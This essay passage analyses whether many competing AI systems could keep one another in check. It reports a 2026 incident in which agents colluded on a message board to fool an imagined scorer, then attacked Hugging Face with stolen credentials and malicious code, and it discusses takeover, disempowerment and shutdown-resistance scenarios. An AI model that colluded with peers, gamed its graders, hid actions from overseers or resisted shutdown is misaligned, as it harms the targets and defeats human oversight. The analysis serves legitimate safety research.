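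The case provides little evidence about diverse systems, because all the agents appear to have come from one developer and the 3,700 names could all belong to copies of one model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. This attack provides better evidence because outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

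OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test in which each had to break into a program using one particular weakness. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them. Within hours, more than fifty agents were posting messages.

They soon worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents then tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. The investigators had AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It classified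 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One of them still reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It took the other agents' conduct as a reason to join, when it should have taken it as a warning. Mutual checks require the opposite, and a larger group makes the problem worse because each new participant adds to the apparent approval.

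Some agents even accepted failure on their own task to help the rest, running experiments that were likely to end their run, sometimes after others had pressed them to keep a promise. The investigators saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. So the agents did not behave like the self-interested players in the payoff table, who would betray each other for a large enough reward. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had received some training in working with others, which may explain their behavior.

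Agents occasionally restrained one another. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email a real researcher to get access to data, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. But the refusal didn't stop the other agents, because the plan could go ahead without everyone.

None of the agents tried to alert a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found at most six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. OpenAI had apparently given the agents no obvious way to report problems and no reward for doing so, so the incident doesn't show what they would have done with a good incentive. Still, a developer can't expect agents to report a problem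 just because some of them recognise it.

The agents also had trouble working together. They ignored each other's requests to wait, overwrote each other's work and mistook one another's identity. After one mix-up, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proves only who sent a message, not that the sender will keep its word. These failures fit Anthropic's remark, quoted by Großmann, that coordination doesn't naturally follow from greater intelligence. They don't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns much more capable systems, but they suggest that there may be a period in which agents want to act together and do it badly.

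### Copies, companions and rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal model. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes as comparable in scale. These agents had similar training, the same kind of task and the same opponent, a scorer they imagined. Once they had found the message board, they could communicate freely. They could also see what others had done and succeed without every agent's help. The large number of agents was almost the only factor on Drexler's list that should have made collusion harder.

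Supporters of diversity can therefore argue that the incident shows the danger of using copies, and they are right that it did not test a system whose members have opposed aims. But OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, and this safeguard, which Drexler relies on too, failed within a day. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which is slight evidence that different models can join the same effort, though two models from one company are hardly rivals.

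Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have shared messages. According to the law firm Steptoe, separate runs in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, most of them by Mythos 5, used a public code repository to leave messages for later agents. But this was again mostly one model communicating with other runs of itself, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents would cooperate with each other.

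The investigation itself used one AI to check others. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse most of it. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the attacking agent had approval from the message board.

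The investigators found no sign that the reviewers were lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed any lies. Even without colluding, the reviewers could fail as a check by treating the attackers' permission from one another as a reason to worry less.

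## Whether a balance of power among AI systems would last

If rival AI systems do restrain one another, they must keep doing so for as long as any of them is dangerous. That could be decades, and the systems will keep improving and multiplying in that time. The restraint would end if one system became strong enough to overpower the others. It would also fail if attacking became so much easier than defending that even a weak system could do terrible damage, or if the systems' reactions to one another escalated out of control, even if none of them won.

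### How a lead could become decisive

A three-month lead may give an AI company more power than it would give a phone company, whose rivals would sell something similar three months later. AI does a growing share of AI research, and the faster that research goes, the more the leading company can achieve before its rivals catch up.

A company can speed up its research as much as its rival does and still end up unable to defend itself. Suppose company B stays three months behind company A. If AI makes research ten times as fast at both companies, those three months contain as much progress as two and a half years used to. If research becomes a hundred times as fast, they contain 25 years of progress, and A attacking B would be like attacking the computer networks of 2001 with the tools of 2026. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead is worth only about six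 months of ordinary progress, which is not decisive.

A could also lengthen its lead by spending its extra revenue on chips or by sabotaging B's experiments.

On the other hand, the leader may slow down first, because ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power. Followers learn from the leader by hiring its staff, training on its public models' answers and skipping the approaches that failed. Following also gets cheaper. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But much of this help depends on the leader selling and publishing its work, which a company that wanted to dominate could stop doing just when its lead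 began to matter.

Better software alone wouldn't let one AI system overpower everyone. The system would also need factories, weapons and electricity, or people willing to supply them, and a government with nuclear missiles could destroy its data centres. Turning a research lead into control of the physical world would take time, and rivals who noticed could use that time to catch up or strike back.

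Amodei now proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI largely by itself. A speed limit would give safety work more time and would also help preserve a balance of power. If nobody may go faster than twice the old pace, a three-month lead can't amount to more than six months of progress at the old pace.

### How close the leading developers are

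First place among the leading developers' public models changes hands quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on this score (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and beat Astra's record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

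Although only three points on this scale separate Astra from Fable 5.1, Epoch AI puts the probability that Astra is more capable at 99%. But Anthropic's next Fable model gained eight points, so a three-point lead probably doesn't last long. The best open-weight model is further behind, and in cyber security it scores about the same as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

Two companies with equally good models may still be very unequal, because the one with more chips can run more copies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so with equally good models the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei thought China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Smuggling narrows the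 gap a little. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. A coalition of the American companies, or a government that took them over, would be much further ahead of everyone else than any single company is now.

All these scores describe public models. Suppose developers A and B release equally good models on the same day, but A finished its model two months earlier and B six months earlier. If both have kept working at the same pace, B is now about four months ahead in private, and outsiders cannot see that lead. Even in public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR evaluation (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

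Rivals can't join forces against a lead they don't know about. They could also attack first because they fear a lead that doesn't exist, according to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. So the public scores are good evidence that no company had a decisive advantage in the autumn of 2026, but they would give little warning if a company were about to gain one.

### When one attacker is enough

Even a perfect balance among the strongest systems is little use if one of the weakest can kill millions of people. Whether a weak system can do this depends on the attack-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to cause a given harm compared with those needed to prevent it.

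Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have both good and bad effects. They have not drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided it by luck. He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on research would not keep the secret for long, and nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal, so the very few people who want to destroy a city would be able to.

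Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

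This is a difficulty for managed misalignment, which deliberately increases the variety of motives and rejects a central coordinator. If an AI agent could use some technology to destroy civilization, each additional agent makes it more likely that at least one will.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the hypothesis to superintelligence. He argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence provides, whether people or machines use it. He gives the example of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One real doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its attacks killed dozens, and Japanese police reportedly found enough of its nerve gas to kill over four million people. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence most of them have lacked.

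An aligned system would refuse the cult's request, but perfectly aligning nearly every system wouldn't protect people from one that agrees. Somebody could build such a system, or remove the safeguards from an open model. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking to cause a pandemic.

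Nielsen also argues that alignment research can increase the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up their development. This is plausible for methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT a success. But a misaligned system might attack without any cult asking it to, so alignment still reduces the number of possible attackers, though it can't be the only protection.

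The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that institutions have coped with most dangerous inventions as problems appeared, and will now have superintelligence to help them. He replies that institutions can keep doing this only if capabilities improve slowly enough for them to adapt. Progress has accelerated since he wrote, which makes his reply more convincing.

Deterrence among AI systems might not protect people from pathogens. States with nuclear weapons hold back partly because retaliation would kill their own people, but a pathogen wouldn't damage the computers an AI system runs on. An AI system that doesn't care about people therefore has little reason to stop another one from releasing a pathogen, unless it still needs people to run the power stations.

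### Patching computers and protecting people

Defenders have better prospects in cyber security. As Naam argues, companies under attack can use the same AI as the attackers to find and repair weaknesses. They also have full access to their own code, can search it for weaknesses before release, and can send each repair to every user. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or malicious AI. Engineers can also prove that some software is secure. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which comes with a mathematical proof that its parts stay isolated from one another. Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood a hacking challenge by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

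But a repair protects only the people who have installed it, and attackers can study it to find the weakness. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome. Software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster. According to Epoch AI data that Stewart linked to in October, cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so the damage may also be slow to appear.

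In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Security experts interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagree about this warning. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, considers a complete takeover nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies, which is a good example of real diversity protecting people. But Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, points out that agents would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world.

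Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, sees computing power as a limit on attackers. A traditional botnet runs on hijacked devices at little cost, but AI agents need expensive chips. A company can cut off agents that use its models, and attackers who use open models still have to pay for computing. This limit will weaken as AI gets cheaper, and it wouldn't stop a swarm of agents that broke into a data centre and ran itself there. A takeover of the entire internet by next autumn still seems unlikely, but even a few days without payment systems would be harmful enough to support Amodei's case for caution.

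Pathogens give defenders much less time. In an earlier essay, which The Free Press Journal summarised, Amodei wrote that the most advanced models already pose "very real risks" to cyber security and that biological risks may soon follow. Suppose an infection doubles every three days and doctors notice it at 100 cases. If nothing slows it, it will reach about 100 million cases after 20 doublings, or 60 days. A software company can update most of its users in that time. For Covid-19, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first approval of a widely tested vaccine. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

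Some biological threats might have no adequate defence. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked and wipe out many species. Nielsen reports that many of the scientists working towards mirror life publicly abandoned the work, which was probably safer than trying to invent a defence later.

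In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for shifting the balance between attack and defence by speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Examples include air filtration and early detection, which can work even against pathogens nobody has seen before, and software with security proofs to defend against hackers. His political argument is that where defence is easy, people can be safe without giving some authority the power to decide who is dangerous.

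If this succeeded, it would help a plural ecosystem more than adding more AI systems would. A single harmful agent could no longer cause a catastrophe alone, and the other agents wouldn't have to outmatch it at every moment. But somebody has to pay for the air filters before the pathogen exists, and AI companies competing for customers have little reason to do so. Speeding up defence alone is also hard, because a model that can find weaknesses to repair can also find them to attack. Nielsen supports this work but admits that he doesn't see a complete path to success.

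Bostrom suggests more targeted limits for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. The world could then have many AI developers and still strictly control the physical steps that turn a design into a weapon. For pathogens, this is more promising than relying on AI systems to stop one another, but it requires every country with such companies to take part and covers only known dangers. Bostrom thinks a general defence against inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would require constant worldwide surveillance.

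### What ecosystems can teach about stability

Supporters of managed misalignment hope that AI systems could have the resilience of a natural ecosystem, which people often attribute to its diversity. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May showed that, in theory, diversity can make an ecosystem less stable.

May considered a community of S species in which each species, left to itself, would return to its usual numbers after a small disturbance. He then let the species affect one another at random. One species affects another with probability C, called the connectance, and the effects vary around zero with standard deviation σ, the interaction strength. A disturbance to one species now spreads to others and may come back amplified. In a large community, disturbances almost certainly die out if

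σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly grow if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. With C = 0.2, a community of 100 species needs σ to be below 0.22, and one of 200 species needs it to be below 0.16. Adding species therefore makes the community less stable unless the interactions get weaker or rarer.

The product SC is roughly the number of others that affect each species. By this formula, a billion AI agents that each deal with twenty others are about as stable as the community of 100 species. A billion agents that all read the same message board and react to one another would be far less stable. May also noted that dividing a community into groups can make it more stable. In one set of computer experiments, communities of twelve species with a connectance of 15% were almost never stable. When species interacted only within three separate groups of four, 35% of the communities were stable. This is a reason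 to let the grid's regional controllers deal mainly with others in their own region.

Yet tropical forests and coral reefs persist with a great many species (Jacquet, 2016), so May's random communities must differ from real ones in some important way. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) showed that stability depends heavily on the type of interaction between species. They calculated how large different communities can be while remaining stable when C is 0.1 and σ is 0.5.

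| How interacting species affect each other | Condition for stability | Fails from |
|---|---|---|
| At random | σ√(SC) < 1 | 41 species |
| One eats the other | σ√(SC) < 2.75 | 303 species |
| Both harm or both help each other | σ√(SC) < 0.61 | 15 species |

When predators multiply, they eat more prey, and the shortage of prey then reduces their numbers again. When two species help each other, changes are amplified instead, because growth in one causes growth in the other. Competition also amplifies changes, because a species that falls behind leaves more for its rival, whose growth then sets it back further.

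If the analogy holds, it doesn't support the idea that conflicting aims are enough to keep AI systems in balance. AI companies that compete for the same customers and chips resemble competing species, and agents that help one another get around restrictions resemble species that help each other. Both relationships make a community less stable. A monitor that earns a reward for each fault it finds in a controller is more like a predator. So the best ecological model for a group of diverse AI systems might be one in which some systems are rewarded for catching others, which designers would have to arrange. How they arranged it would also matter, because Allesina and Tang found that predator-prey communities were less stable with the structure of a realistic food web than with predators and prey paired at random.

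The 1 in May's formula stands for how strongly each species limits its own growth. Halving this self-limitation also halves the greatest interaction strength at which the group stays stable. AI agents that can easily copy themselves may limit their own growth very little, so capping each system's computing power could help stabilise the whole group.

Nobody has measured C or σ for AI agents, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many of them would be too many. It also applies only to small disturbances near an equilibrium, and fast-improving AI systems may never settle into one. Unlike species, AI agents may be able to rewrite themselves overnight and agree on a joint plan. Still, interacting programs can amplify one another's reactions. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which, as Nielsen notes, markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes.

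Stability in May's sense also doesn't guarantee that people would be safe. A world that one AI system controlled completely might return to its usual state after every disturbance, including every human attempt to change it. A forest can survive for millions of years while many of its species die out, and an ecosystem of AI systems might likewise last while people died out.

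## Whether people would keep control in a world of competing AI systems

Even a lasting balance among AI systems would protect people only if the systems, or the rules they compete under, gave people's interests some weight. Suppose a hundred AI-run companies supply a country's electricity, none can overpower the rest, and each stops the others from sabotaging the grid. The people who live there could still find that they can't afford the electricity, that nobody needs their work and that complaining has no effect.

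### When restraint costs money

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the problem with a fishing fleet. A hundred boats are heading out when a radio message tells them to turn back because somebody has sighted whales. Ninety obey, but the other ten carry on and come home with their catch, while the captains who obeyed have nothing to sell. At the next warning, fewer captains will have a reason to turn back.

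A balance of power doesn't help here, because no boat overpowered another. Suppose the ten owners invest their extra profit in new boats, and their fleets grow 10% faster each season than the others. After about 23 seasons, they would own half the boats. People can copy AI agents in minutes, so the equivalent of a season might be a day.

Norms, reputation and law make it easier for people to hold back. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents don't yet have this "social fabric". They still consider training safe agents essential, because an ecosystem with more of them is probably safer, but training doesn't determine which agents prosper.

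The example applies only when restraint puts a competitor at a disadvantage, and often it doesn't. A supplier whose AI overcharges customers may lose them, so competition discourages bad behaviour that customers notice. But it encourages bad behaviour when the harm falls on somebody else, such as the whales, or when nobody finds out.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the argument more general. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all these conditions, since companies will copy and adapt whichever agents work best. Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents with weak constraints, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and occasionally something more profitable. On the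 grid, a controller that overheats the river only when no inspector is watching will produce slightly cheaper power, even if neither the controller nor its owner wishes anyone harm.

This is a difficulty for managed misalignment, which creates variation on purpose. Hendrycks cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster the more its members vary. A diverse population of AI systems could therefore adapt faster to whatever competition rewards, and might lose its diversity as the successful kinds replaced the rest.

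But the three conditions show only that selection will occur, not how strong it will be or what it will favour. People bred wolves into dogs by choosing the friendly ones, and customers could likewise choose trustworthy AI. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is an open question. He worries that agents will succeed by merely appearing useful, and that people will lose control over which systems are selected once AI systems design their own successors.

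Hendrycks nevertheless thinks the best defence against a single selfish AI system may be a group of systems with differing goals, which he calls an AI Leviathan. But the group might collude against people unless it depended on them, and people have little to offer advanced AI. Engineers could build in some dependence, though Hendrycks expects competition to gradually remove it, because systems that don't need people can work more efficiently.

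### Companies that no longer need people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes how competition could push people out of the economy without any one company or AI system being to blame. In his story, software first assists managers and then replaces them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, until together they can mine, build and generate power without outside help. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and the companies' goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that consumers are harmed. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

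Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. All the versions end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and she catches up. Similarly, if people aligned or shut down one company's AI, the competitive pressure would remain. Critch therefore wants to reduce that pressure as well as improve individual systems.

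An obvious objection is that shareholders need oxygen too, so an AI that served its company's owners would warn them of the danger and try to negotiate a treaty with the other companies. Keeping everyone alive would also cost such a rich economy very little. The story therefore seems to require AI systems that don't serve their owners.

Part of the answer is that an AI can serve its owners imperfectly. Suppose a board wants its AI to ask before every major decision. This makes the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the AI to stop asking, and it obeys. Every board might prefer that all of them slowed down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. People could lose control this way even with obedient AI, although extinction seems much less likely if the systems still tell their owners what is happening. Supporters of the fallback also can't rely on this objection,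 because they start from the premise that nobody can make AI systems that reliably serve their owners.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control permanently without any AI system trying to take it. In the paper's account, economies, cultures and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because none of the three can function without people. AI that did people's work better than they do would weaken both that influence and that dependence.

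In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. The people who do the work therefore also decide much of what the economy produces. If AI does the work instead, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies produce what those owners want. In the milder version, people live well on dividends or state payments but have little say over what the economy does. In the worse version, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, so a household might have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford heating. In one scenario in the paper, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that people were safe.

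Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers eventually lost them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea might spread with very few human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A short prompt could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, but people who get their news, advice and companionship from AI may find it hard to notice a more harmful cultural change, or to organise against it.

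States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore its citizens. If AI also ran the police and the army, there would be no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on protesters. Citizens might still have the right to object, but Großmann points out that AI makes it easy to submit enough comments, applications and legal filings to overwhelm institutions built for the volume people can produce. Officials might then never notice a real citizen's complaint.

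The state could try to correct the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their wealth to lobby against the tax.

None of this is inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income, though Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment would probably provoke resistance. If people lose their jobs while governments still need human soldiers, citizens can force a change of course, but they may not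 be able to if the army is automated first.

A single AI system wouldn't give people this leverage back, since it wouldn't need human workers either. But competition puts any company or country that voluntarily keeps people in charge at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

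### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved groups

Some experimental evidence suggests that a group of AI agents can behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using the same twelve tasks for both. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and in the real case a lender had pursued higher profits through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis.

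An AI judge scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business value but lower on ethics. The ethics gap was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale, and 2.27 points when the researchers left out cases in which an agent had refused the task. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the AI judge.

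The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely thought about ethics. Some agents with broader jobs did raise concerns, and the others stopped emailing them. Much like the captains who turned back, they lost influence by showing restraint, and the work went ahead without them. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's refusal also didn't stop the rest.

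A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better on most of the tasks. The table shows how much lower the teams' average ethics scores were than the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Better training can therefore nearly close the gap, but it didn't do so everywhere. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. The teams consisted of copies working towards a shared goal, so the experiment doesn't show how rivals with different aims would behave.

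De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, isolated the effect of peer pressure. They put 50 copies of a model in a group and had them choose between two opinions, such as being for or against immigration. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and then chose its own. The researchers did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and found that a simple formula fitted nearly all the results. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

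½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for the first opinion. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject. With β = 2 and h = 0.25, for example, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 73% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, about 90% of the group will keep holding it for a long time.

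By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% with a small ChatGPT model. A minority could also cause lasting change. On a question about gender, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, where the model's own preference was stronger, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

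The agents in this experiment had no memory and couldn't give reasons, and "aligned" meant only that they followed the model's usual preference. Some of the choices were harmless, such as pizza or pasta. Each group again consisted of copies of one model, so a mixture of models might be harder to sway. Großmann adds that neither study shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Still, the studies make it risky to assume that good members will form a good group, and they give no reason to expect one from bad members.

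### AI representatives

If AI companies negotiate too quickly for people to follow, people could use their own AI systems to negotiate for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such delegates as one way to strengthen human influence. A household's delegate could bargain over its electricity contract, read draft laws and argue the household's case before the regulator.

A household that relies on an AI delegate needs one that reliably serves it, which is the alignment problem again, though sometimes in an easier form. The household can compare its electricity bill with the neighbours' and replace a delegate that does badly. It can't judge a political deal this way if the effects take twenty years to appear. Competition would also push delegates to act without consulting their owners, because one that stops to ask will lose deals to one that doesn't.

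Even a perfectly loyal delegate needs something to bargain with. A trade union can win higher wages because its members can stop working. If nobody needs a household's work, its delegate can bargain only with the household's property, votes and legal rights. Delegates would therefore be most useful if people used them to secure those rights while people's work is still needed.

### Rights and trade

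Another proposal is to give AI systems that don't care about people a reason to keep the peace. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that under present law, people and AI systems with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off at peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then gain more from trading than from fighting. *Beyond Control: The Strategic Case for AI Rights* gives the example of an AI that trades a cancer cure for computing power to pursue its own goals.

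This proposal requires less alignment than the others because it relies on the AI's self-interest, but it depends on people having enough to offer. Suppose an AI gains 10 a year from trading with people and could gain 100 by seizing what they own, which would end the trade. Ignoring interest, the AI gains more from peace if it expects the trade to last more than ten years. If machines come to do nearly everything better than people and the yearly gain falls to 1, the trade would have to last more than a hundred years. The risk of losing a war is another reason for the AI to keep the peace, but that risk falls as AI gets stronger. Some AI systems may not be self-interested in this way. In the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, agents accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group.

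Having many AI systems might help people keep control. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that legal rights would also protect AI systems from one another, so they would have a reason to uphold the law even if they had nothing to fear from people. But the systems could agree to respect one another's property and not people's. Laws that protected slave owners' property from other slave owners did nothing for the slaves.

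Peaceful trade could also lead to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 5%. After 35 years, people will be over five times as rich as before, but the AI systems will own more than half of all wealth, even if they never break a contract.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest restricting AI ownership of assets. Hendrycks advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because people would then lose influence over which systems survive and spread. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance rights against one another, and that the law poses no substantive obstacle to an off-switch for AI systems with rights. This may be correct, but a court's permission to switch off an AI is of little use if the AI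 can resist. An off-switch also brings back some of the danger that Salib and Goldstein want to remove, since an AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to attack first.

### Broad access to AI

The broad access to AI that Naam favours could help people start businesses and check what officials tell them. But it gives people power only if the AI systems serve their users. If a billion people rely on assistants that quietly favour the companies that made them, those companies hold the power. Assistants with aims of their own would have access to all those users' bank accounts and could use the money to pursue those aims.

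If everyone has access to the same AI assistant, it gives nobody an advantage, and much of the income from AI may go to the owners of chips, land and power stations. Wider ownership of these assets would give more people a share of that income, but it might not preserve their power. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

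Broad access to AI assistants might work even if some assistants were disloyal, as long as most of them served their users most of the time. Today's assistants may already do so on ordinary tasks. But to compete with companies run by superintelligent AI, people would need assistants about as capable as those companies' systems, and nobody yet knows how to align systems that capable.

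## Rules and institutions a plural ecosystem would need

If people can't make AI systems loyal, they might still be able to deter disloyalty with penalties. Banks follow many rules that their managers would rather ignore, because breaking them leads to fines and lost licences. Supporters of relying on many AI systems hope that similar rules would work on AI agents, whatever the agents' aims.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

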